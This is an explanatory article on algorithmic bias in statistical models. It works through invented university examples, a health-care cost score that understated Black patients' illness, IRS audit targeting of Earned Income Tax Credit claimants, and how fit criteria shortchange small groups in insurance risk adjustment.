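# Algorithmic bias in models that fit their data: how the fit criterion and the training data produce it

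## How can a model be accurate and biased at the same time?

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to produce results that are systematically worse, or less accurate, for some groups of people than for others. Such systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Most are statistical models, in which a program finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict something about new people. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dates the academic field to the late 1990s. The subject reached a wider public through investigations such as the 2016 one by the news organisation ProPublica, which examined a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

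Some biased models predict badly, but a model can also match its records closely and still treat a group in a way that people find unacceptable. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximizes a lender's profit while refusing loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

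### The parts of a learned model

Fazelpour and Danks's *Algorithmic bias* (2021) uses the running example of a university that wants to predict how its students will do. The university starts with records of past students, one row per student. Some columns hold input features, which are what the university knows when it makes the prediction, such as school grades and the school attended. Another column holds the target, the recorded quantity that the model has to predict, such as the first-year mark or whether the student left before the second year.

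The university also needs a fit criterion, which measures how far the predictions are from the recorded targets. A common one is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the recorded values. Training searches for the model that makes this number small. Suppose three past students had identical inputs and first-year marks of 50, 55 and 60. Predicting their average, 55, for all of them gives a total squared error of 25 + 0 + 25 = 50, while predicting 60 gives 100 + 25 + 0 = 125. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), the score with the least squared error is always the average target among people with the same inputs, written r(x) = E[Y | X = x]. When the target is a yes or a no, that average is a probability.

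The best-fitting score is an average of the recorded marks, so if one group's marks are five points too low, its scores will be five points too low as well. Developers normally check a model on "held-out" records, which they kept back from training. A model that does well on these records is accurate to the data, but the check will not detect the five-point error because the held-out marks contain it too.

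The decision threshold comes last and turns a score into an action, for example "flag every student whose chance of leaving is above one half". One half is the right threshold only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If missing a student who leaves is four times as harmful as flagging one who would have stayed, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth.

People choose all five parts, but they usually leave the weight of each input to the computer. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish the "trainer", the procedure that builds a model from data, from the "screener", the finished model that scores applicants. They argue that the screener follows more or less mechanically from the records, the available inputs and the target, so anyone looking for discrimination should examine the choices that went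 into the trainer.

### Reading a table of counts

Suppose the university's model predicts which students will leave in their first year. It produces only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1, and the university flags every student who scores 0.6. These invented counts show what happened to 100 students in each of two groups.

| | Group A, left | Group A, stayed | Group B, left | Group B, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
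| Flagged (score 0.6) | 12 | 8 | 36 | 24 |
| Not flagged (score 0.1) | 8 | 72 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Calibration across groups means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. The model is exactly calibrated in this sense. Among flagged students, 60% left in each group (12 of 20 in group A and 36 of 60 in group B), and among unflagged students, 10% left in each group.

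The error rates look at the same counts from the students' side. The false positive rate is the share flagged among those who stayed, and it is 8/80 = 10% in group A but 24/60 = 40% in group B. The false negative rate is the share not flagged among those who left: 8/20 = 40% in group A, 4/40 = 10% in group B. So a student in group B who was never going to leave was four times as likely to get a flag, from a score that means the same thing in both groups. (When base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general equalize all of these measures.)

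Overall, the flags were right for 156 of the 200 students, or 78%, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been right for 140, or 70%. The overall figure also doesn't show how the errors differ between the groups. Which group is worse off depends on how the flags are used. If a flag brings free tutoring, group B gets more help, and group A has more students who needed it and missed out. If a flag counts against an application for financial aid, group B is worse off. Fazelpour and Danks make this point about code in general, arguing that the same model can harm a group in one use and benefit it in another.

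### Biased by what standard?

Much of the trouble comes from the word "bias", which *Five views on the foundations of data science* calls perhaps "the most useless word in data science" because it covers everything from harmless statistical patterns to racism. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it neutrally as "deviation from a standard". Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, find this too broad, because a burglary deviates from the standard of legal behaviour but nobody would call it biased. They follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly and define bias as the breaking of a symmetry that matters in the context, which covers both a loaded coin and a prejudiced employer. In practice, both definitions imply that anyone who calls something biased should name the standard they are using.

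A model that fits its data can be judged against the recorded data, the true quantity that the decision is about, or a moral or legal norm. A second invented example illustrates how these standards can differ. The university now scores applicants. It cares about the mark a student will reach by graduation, but it has first-year marks on file. Students from poorly funded schools lose five points in their first year and make them up later.

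| School and preparation | Group A | Group B | Final mark | First-year mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded, strong | 60 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Well funded, weak | 20 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Poorly funded, strong | 5 | 40 | 80 | 75 |
| Poorly funded, weak | 15 | 40 | 60 | 55 |

A model that predicted the first-year mark perfectly would have no bias relative to the records, but it would place every applicant from a poorly funded school five points below their final mark. Of the 100 applicants in group B, 80 come from such schools, compared with 20 in group A. The first-year mark is a proxy target, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, as medical costs were used in place of illness in a well-known American health-care score.

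If the university instead waits three years and trains the model on final marks, the model is faithful to both the records and the outcome of interest. Group A still averages 73 and group B 71, because more of group A's members arrive with strong preparation. Whether that gap is a bias depends on a norm. Someone who thinks a public university should not pass on the effects of unequal school funding will say it is. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) write in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that if crime could be measured perfectly, the data would be unbiased statistically but not normatively, because crime rates reflect social conditions and the way a society defines crime. *It's complicated (2025)*, on the European Union's AI Act, cites a similar legal distinction, Hacker's division of data problems into "biased training data" and "unequal ground truth".

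Authors define "statistical bias" differently. Fazelpour and Danks use it for predictions that depart from the training data. Mitchell and colleagues use it for a mismatch between the training data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. The perfect predictor of first-year marks has no bias under the first definition, but has a lot under the second if it is judged as a predictor of final marks. A developer and a critic can therefore disagree about whether the model is biased and both be right.

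Sometimes a model cannot meet every standard at once. Danks and London describe a model with access to an informative characteristic that the law forbids it to use. The model departs from the legal standard if it uses the characteristic and from the statistical standard if it doesn't. They also think it can be right to train a model on deliberately unrepresentative data, for example in a system that allocates health care, if representative data would preserve an injustice.

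### Splitting a gap into its sources

How much of a gap between groups was there already, and how much did the builders of the model add? Kleinberg and colleagues answer with a short piece of algebra. Let x be the complete description of an applicant, p(x) the share of the advantaged group with that description, and q(x) the share of the disadvantaged group. For any quantity v, the gap between the group averages is

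D(v) = Σₓ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x).

Four quantities matter. The true outcome is f. The outcome that the designer decides to measure is g. The designer does not see all of x, only a reduced version r(x), so the score has to be some function h of r(x), written h∘r. And h itself has to come from limited training data, which yields an estimate t. The gap in the final scores is therefore D(t∘r), and

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)].

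This sum telescopes, so the intermediate terms cancel and leave only the left-hand side. D(f) is the existing structural gap. The brackets are, in order, the amounts added by the choice of outcome measure, the choice of inputs, and the training procedure.

For the applicants in the table above, final marks average 73 in group A and 71 in group B, so D(f) = 2. First-year marks average 72 and 67, so D(g) = 5. The choice of outcome therefore added 3 points to the gap between the groups.

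Suppose next that the university records only which kind of school an applicant attended. Its best prediction for each applicant is then the average first-year mark of students from that kind of school, which is 75 for well-funded schools and 64 for poorly funded ones. Group A's predictions average 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 64 = 72.8, and group B's average 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 64 = 66.2. The gap is 6.6, of which 1.6 comes from recording only the kind of school. This hurts the 40 well-prepared members of group B at poorly funded schools, who now get the same score as their weakest classmates.

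Finally, the training records contain few students from poorly funded schools, and those few happened to do worse than usual, so the model's estimate for such schools comes out at 60, not 64. The averages become 72 and 63. The gap is now 9, and training added 2.4:

9 = 2 + 3 + 1.6 + 2.4.

Seven of the nine points came from the way the university built its model.

The equation is an identity that holds for any four functions, which limits what it can prove. A real university could not fill in the numbers because it does not know f. The added terms can also be negative. If the university had collected no inputs, every applicant would have received the same score, and the sum would have been 0 = 2 + 3 − 5 + 0. The gap would have disappeared, but the model would have been useless. In practice, an investigator can change the target, the inputs or the training data and see how the gap changes.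 Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to keep the materials needed to do this.

### Is the bias in the data?

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening photographs turned a blurred but recognizable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. His main opponent in the argument that followed was the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, then at Google. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) treats LeCun's remark as the common view among AI researchers and argues against it.

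In Stinson's best example, which involves no machine learning, Toronto-area school boards filled their online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was correct, so the boards could not have removed the bias by correcting the data. The fault lay in using alphabetical order to fill the classes, and Stinson thinks learned models can go wrong in the same way.

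Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that a model does not merely reflect its dataset. Hooker says that design choices such as the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a technique that protects individual records, can change accuracy for under-represented groups. *Faces of Fairness (2025)*, on software that reads facial expressions, cites evidence that a network's architecture can itself be a source of bias, though it acknowledges that skewed data can make the bias worse.

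Kleinberg and colleagues blame bias from unrepresentative samples on "the skewed data itself", and add that people who learned from the same records would form the same mistaken impressions. But their decomposition also includes a term for the training procedure, and they treat the selection of data as a human decision open to scrutiny. Some of the disagreement over whether the data or the design is at fault is therefore about words. If a university trains a model on first-year marks, the resulting problem can be called a data problem because it lies in the marks, or a design problem because someone chose to use them.

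How much can reasonable changes to the model or its training change the gap between groups if the data stay the same? This is a factual question, and the answer matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money on better data or on a different model. *Bias in the Machine?* reports Hooker's two conditions for fixing the bias through data alone. Developers must know in advance which sensitive attributes are behind the harm, and they must have complete and reliable labels for those attributes, which they rarely have.

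## What happens when a model predicts a convenient stand-in for what matters?

The university in the earlier example trained its model to predict first-year marks because it had them on file, and that choice added three points to the gap between the groups. Real organisations often choose a proxy target for similar reasons. A health insurer has a record of every bill it has paid, but not of how ill its members are. A tax agency can look for several kinds of error, some much cheaper to check than others. In both fields, researchers have changed the target while keeping the records fixed, to see whom the model then ranks highest.

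### A health score trained on costs

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

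The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, their doctor received a prompt to consider enrolment, along with some background information.

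The software predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but the developers left race out.

The score was roughly calibrated across groups as a predictor of cost, its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who ran this check would have found little evidence of bias.

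The researchers also used the patients' medical records to run the same check on health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The score was therefore calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness, even though the programme is meant for people who are ill.

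Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

Suppose a health system spends $5,000 a year per condition on White patients and $4,000 on Black patients. A model that correctly predicts each patient's cost will then give the same score, $20,000, to White patients with four conditions and Black patients with five. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the health system does spend less on Black patients with the same number of conditions.

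The overall averages don't show this, because Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but also had more active conditions (an average of 1.9 against 1.2). The types of spending also differed, with Black patients having lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending differed. Lack of insurance was not the reason in this sample, but poorer patients can still struggle to find transport or take time off work. Distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices may also contribute. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

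### Changing only the target

To measure how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on a random two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. They trained all three in the same way and again left out race. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score.

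| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is the best at predicting its own target, but the others are never more than about four percentage points behind. Someone comparing the models on prediction alone could reasonably have chosen any of them. But the Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high under the chronic-conditions model as under the total-cost model.

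The study is better known for a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile of the score. That increase comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers took the original score and swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These swaps use the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows when it computes the score. The simulation therefore measures the distortion with hindsight, and the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

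Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2%.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The company also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, a total of 48,772 more. The researchers and the company then trained the model to predict an index that combined health and cost instead of future cost alone, keeping the company's sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers kept working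 with the company, unpaid, and hoped to get the improvements into a later version of the product.

### Was cost a reasonable target?

Developers have good reasons to predict cost. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills seem to offer the largest savings. Costs are also well measured and easy to find in insurance data. The manufacturer was following normal practice. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs.

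But these programmes don't reduce every kind of cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, they mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that would put a patient in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. A manager who cared only about the budget should therefore want to predict avoidable costs. Total cost was the weaker target even for saving money. The top group from the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model, and it also included more Black patients. The top group from the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2%, almost as much as the total-cost model's.

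Total cost is a sensible target for an insurer that only wants to forecast its bills. The problem came from using that forecast to decide who should get care.

A count of chronic conditions may still understate Black patients' illness, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits per year (4.31 against 4.94). None of these targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, and the experiment did not test that assumption.

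### Which tax errors should an audit look for?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has to choose what to predict when it decides whom to audit. Much of the argument concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and middle-income workers that is refundable, meaning the government pays it even to people who owe no tax.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not collect data on race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, which is why their main results are ranges. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited about half a percent of all returns.

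In the researchers' main calculation, about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants at more than four times the rate of non-claimants. Around 70% arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, though other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32% and 83%. By the lower estimate of the disparity, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

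Deliberate discrimination by examiners is an unlikely explanation, because a program called the Dependent Database, which does not use race, automatically selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns.

Black claimants tended to have more underreported tax, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. The researchers found this using nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS had picked taxpayers at random and checked their returns almost line by line. They could not rely on ordinary audits for this comparison, because those reveal errors only on the returns that the IRS chose to check.

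The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. Each time, they ranked the randomly audited returns by some quantity and selected from the top until they reached the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants, about 1.45%.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
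| Largest credit overclaims, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreported tax, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The predictions came from a random forest, a model that averages the output of many decision trees, using largely the same information that the IRS has when it selects returns. Black claimants are audited at a much higher rate than other claimants when audits target overclaimed credits, and at a much lower rate when audits target all underreported tax.

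The reversal happens because people underpay in different ways. One claimant might wrongly list a child and receive $5,000 too much in credits. Another might hide most of the income from a business, which saves $18,000 in tax and also makes the owner look poor enough to claim a $2,000 credit. The first claimant ranks higher by overclaimed credits ($5,000 against $2,000), but the business owner ranks higher by total underreported tax ($20,000 against $5,000). The law caps credits (the largest EITC payment in 2014 was $6,143), but people can hide any amount of income.

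In the random audits, 26.6% of Black claimants and 16.3% of non-Black claimants had listed a dependent who did not qualify. But only 0.05% of Black claimants were in the top 1% of business-income underreporters, compared with 0.21% of non-Black claimants. When the researchers selected the returns with the largest actual overclaimed credits, 80% had an ineligible dependent. When they instead selected those with the largest total underreporting, 86% had understated business income.

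Some of the mistakes about children probably come from the rules for claiming them. A person who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even when helping to support that child. Elzayn and colleagues think this restriction is one likely reason for the difference in error rates, because Black Americans have lower marriage rates.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap. The actual difference in audit rates among claimants was 1.96 percentage points, but choosing audits with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims would have produced a difference of only 1.08 points. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that uneven prediction errors explain some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a child qualifies, and those records more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black.

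The IRS keeps the details of its system confidential, so it is also somewhat uncertain what the system was optimizing. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people ineligible for credits, and the researchers' own model of credit overclaims produced a racial gap close to the real one. This is good evidence that the target contributed to the gap, though the simulation did not test the IRS's actual model.

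### The chance of an error or its size

An agency that cares about all unpaid tax must still choose whether to predict how likely a return is to be wrong or how much money is missing. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two using the IRS's random audits from 2010 to 2014. They looked at income instead of race and included all taxpayers, not only those who claimed the EITC.

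Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $400, and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts the chance of an error ranks the first taxpayer higher, but one that predicts the expected extra amount owed ranks the second higher, because 0.4 × $20,000 is $8,000 and 0.95 × $400 is $380.

The researchers counted a return as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200. They let each model select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years. One model used linear discriminant analysis, a simple method similar to the one the IRS has used historically. The others used random forests or gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

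| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits finding no significant error | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | Chance of an error | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | $4.05bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
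| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.20bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn |

Among the models that predict the chance of an error, the flexible ones were better at avoiding pointless audits but found less money than the simple one. They also shifted audits toward lower-income taxpayers. The random forest selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, although the random audits showed that both the rate of misreporting and the average amount were highest near the top. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high-income returns are harder to predict. If so, a model that selects the returns it rates most likely to contain errors will pass over rich taxpayers, however large their errors might be.

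When the random forest predicted the amount instead, it found more than three times as much unpaid tax. Audit rates now rose with income across almost the whole range, close to the pattern that perfect knowledge of the errors would have produced. But nearly a quarter of these audits would have fallen on people who had made no significant error, compared with 3.5% before (fourth column of the table).

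The researchers also kept the old target but constrained the random forest to treat income groups more equally. Requiring it to catch the same share of misreporters in every income group cut the tax found from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion. A milder rule, that audit rates could not fall as income rose, reduced that total by only about $50 million, but it was still far below the total found by the models that predict dollar amounts.

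### Do cheap audits justify the old targets?

The IRS has a practical reason to concentrate on credits. It can check most credit claims by mail, but finding hidden business income takes more time and more experienced staff. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing an EITC return costs the agency $369.70 if the taxpayer has substantial business income and $23.09 if not. If the IRS switched from predicting overclaimed credits to predicting total underreporting, the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to about $345.

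The unpaid tax on the average selected return would rise as well, from $5,952 to $10,164. If the IRS can afford the same number of audits, it would spend roughly $310 more on each and find about $4,200 more, so the switch is clearly worthwhile. With a fixed budget the comparison looks different, because the agency could afford only about a tenth as many audits. On these averages, each dollar spent on audits would find about $180 under the credit target and $30 under the broader one. (This exaggerates the difference, since a shorter list would contain the larger cases.)

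Black and colleagues tested the cost argument by giving each model a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time for these audits in an average year. An audit in the top tenth of the income distribution could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When they chose returns from the top of each model's list until the money ran out, the returns chosen with the random forest that predicted amounts yielded only $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the one that predicted the chance of an error. They then chose returns by the predicted gain per dollar of audit cost. The totals rose to $21.1 billion and $19.0 billion respectively, but almost all the audits fell on lower-income taxpayers with both models.

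The argument from cost holds up if the IRS has little money and measures success by revenue per dollar spent. It is weaker as a defence of the whole system, because the low cost of EITC audits depends partly on the IRS's own procedures. The agency conducts most of these audits by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of EITC audits by post ended with a finding against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient.

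*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raises a related problem with another proxy target, whether an audit changed the return. The IRS counts an unanswered audit as one that led to a "change", and therefore as a success, and it uses past results to plan future audits. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to respond to the agency's letters. GAO warned that the IRS could end up selecting the kinds of people who don't reply, whether or not they have broken the rules.

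The IRS's costs also leave out the burden on taxpayers. About two thirds of EITC audits take place before the agency pays the refund, so a family may have to wait months for money it needs for rent.

Another defence of the credit target is that overclaims are a large and politically sensitive problem. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, a total of about $28.1 billion. The political pressure dates back to at least 1997, when the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement of the EITC in a deal with House Republicans to preserve its funding. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that reports on improper payments led Congress and government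 watchdogs to push for more EITC audits.

This is a good reason to check credit claims, but it doesn't show that the IRS should prioritize them over other unpaid tax. The agency projected the total tax gap at $540 billion a year for 2017 to 2019, many times the improper payments on credits. Elzayn and colleagues also point out that Congress does not require the IRS to give overclaims priority. Federal law requires the agency to measure improper payments, which means some random audits of EITC returns, but the IRS can decide how many ordinary audits to carry out.

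### What the IRS has changed

In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then IRS commissioner, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. He said the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". That September the IRS (2023) told the committee that its own work had validated the general findings of the research. It promised to substantially reduce the number of postal audits aimed at refundable credits and to test two alternative ways of selecting EITC returns. It had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live. Werfel explained in *Prepared Remarks* (2023) that the agency had developed this update between 2020 and 2022, before the Stanford-led team published its first results.

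*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the agency, is the most detailed account of what followed. It confirms that the IRS cut these audits significantly and introduced a new scoring model in 2024. That model still works through the Dependent Database.

One of the two pilots uses machine learning to find returns that break the eligibility rules for credits. It may reduce prediction errors, but its target is much the same as before. The other pilot is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues recommended. It selects EITC and other refundable-credit returns based on their business expenses and checks them by post, which could make it cheaper to pursue errors other than mistakes about children. The IRS started this pilot in August 2024 and believed that focusing on larger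 businesses might reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those eligible for audit.

The effect of these changes is unclear. By May 2025 the IRS had no results to report and, according to TIGTA, had not set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. The agency agreed to set such goals and to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It had also filled in many missing parental records, but the gaps in those records remained larger for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity had also been unable to judge whether the new measures would work.

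To lower the share of EITC audits that fall on Black taxpayers, the IRS has to change how it selects audits, not just do fewer of them. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits. If the IRS halves the number of audits but selects them the same way, fewer Black taxpayers will be audited, but their share will still be about 43%.

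Since then the IRS has lost many of the people it would need for more complicated audits. CFO Brew reported in 2026 that the agency's examination and collection staff had fallen from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 by January 2026, and that new audits of individuals fell by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The tax that the IRS proposed after in-person field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, according to Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site. The amount from postal audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025. Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (2026) reports that audits still fall most heavily on people with the highest and lowest incomes. Almost all of the racial gap in 2014 came from postal audits, though these newer figures do not measure that gap.

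## Why can a good overall fit serve some groups badly?

The health score and the tax audits went wrong largely because of their targets. But a model can also serve a group badly when its target is right and every record is correct. Most fit criteria average the errors of everyone in the data, so a small group's errors have little effect on the average.

Suppose nine people in ten have an outcome of 10 and one in ten has an outcome of 20. The model has no input that distinguishes the two groups, so it must predict the same number for everyone. The best number depends on the fit criterion.

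| What training minimizes | Best prediction | Error for the majority | Error for the minority | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Absolute error | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Error of the worse-off group | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. Absolute error, the distance between prediction and outcome, is smallest at the median, 10. Raising the prediction from 10 to 11 would move it one point closer to the outcome for one person in ten and one point further away for the other nine, so the minority has no influence on the answer. The same thing happens when a model always outputs the most likely label. The third criterion ignores group sizes, so it would give 15 even if the minority were one person in a thousand.

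Predicting 10 for everyone gives the smallest total error. Someone who thinks that no group should do much worse than another will choose 15 instead, although the average error is then five times as large. If the model gets an input that identifies the minority, this choice is no longer necessary, because the model can predict 10 for the majority and 20 for the minority.

### Paying insurers for sick members

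American health insurance has the same problem on a large scale. Competing insurers must accept every applicant in both Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people, and the Marketplaces, where people without other cover can buy insurance. To protect insurers with sicker members from losses, the government uses risk adjustment, which changes insurers' payments according to each member's predicted cost. For 2025, insurers with healthier members in the individual and small-group markets owe $11.2 billion to those with sicker members, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurers owe $11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges*.

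The standard formulas are linear regressions. They add up an amount for a member's age and sex and further amounts for diagnosed conditions, and training finds the amounts that minimize squared error. Researchers usually judge the result by R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)² / Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²

Here Yᵢ is person i's actual cost, Ŷᵢ is the predicted cost and Ȳ is the average cost. A formula that predicts every person's cost exactly has an R-squared of 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone has an R-squared of 0.

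Rose and McGuire (2018), in *Limitations of P-Values and R2 for Stepwise Regression Building*, built such formulas from the insurance records of 4 million people. Their first version used age, sex and 75 categories of illness, and had an R-squared of 13.1%, similar to the 12% typical for Medicare. People with mental health or substance use disorders made up 13.8% of the sample. Their care cost an average of $11,346 a year, and the formula predicted an average of $2,822 too little. The errors in this kind of regression cancel out, so the formula must have predicted an average of about $450 too much for everyone else.

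Developers often build formulas in steps, adding or removing a few categories at a time and keeping the changes that improve the fit. Rose and McGuire examined how several such steps would affect R-squared and the underpayment. The percentages in the table are relative to the formula before each change.

| Change to the formula | R-squared | Underpayment for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Add two mental health categories | Rises 2% | Falls 31% |
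| Then add two substance use categories | No change | Falls a further 11% |
| Then remove the liver categories | No change | Rises 2% |
| Or remove the kidney categories instead | Falls 18% | Falls 2% |

A search that maximizes R-squared, and prefers the shorter formula when two are tied, would drop the substance use and liver categories, and dropping the liver categories would probably hurt people with liver disease. But a search aimed only at reducing the underpayment for mental illness would drop the kidney categories, which would be bad for people with kidney disease. Significance tests were little help because, with 4 million people, all but three variables in the first formula were significant, including some for very rare conditions.

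These changes hardly affect R-squared because medical costs vary so much from person to person. Suppose their standard deviation is $20,000, which makes the variance 400 million. Adding $2,822 to the prediction for each member of the underpaid group and subtracting $452 from everyone else's would bring both groups' average errors to zero. This would reduce the mean squared error by 0.138 × 2,822² + 0.862 × 452², or about 1.3 million, and so raise R-squared by only 0.3 percentage points.

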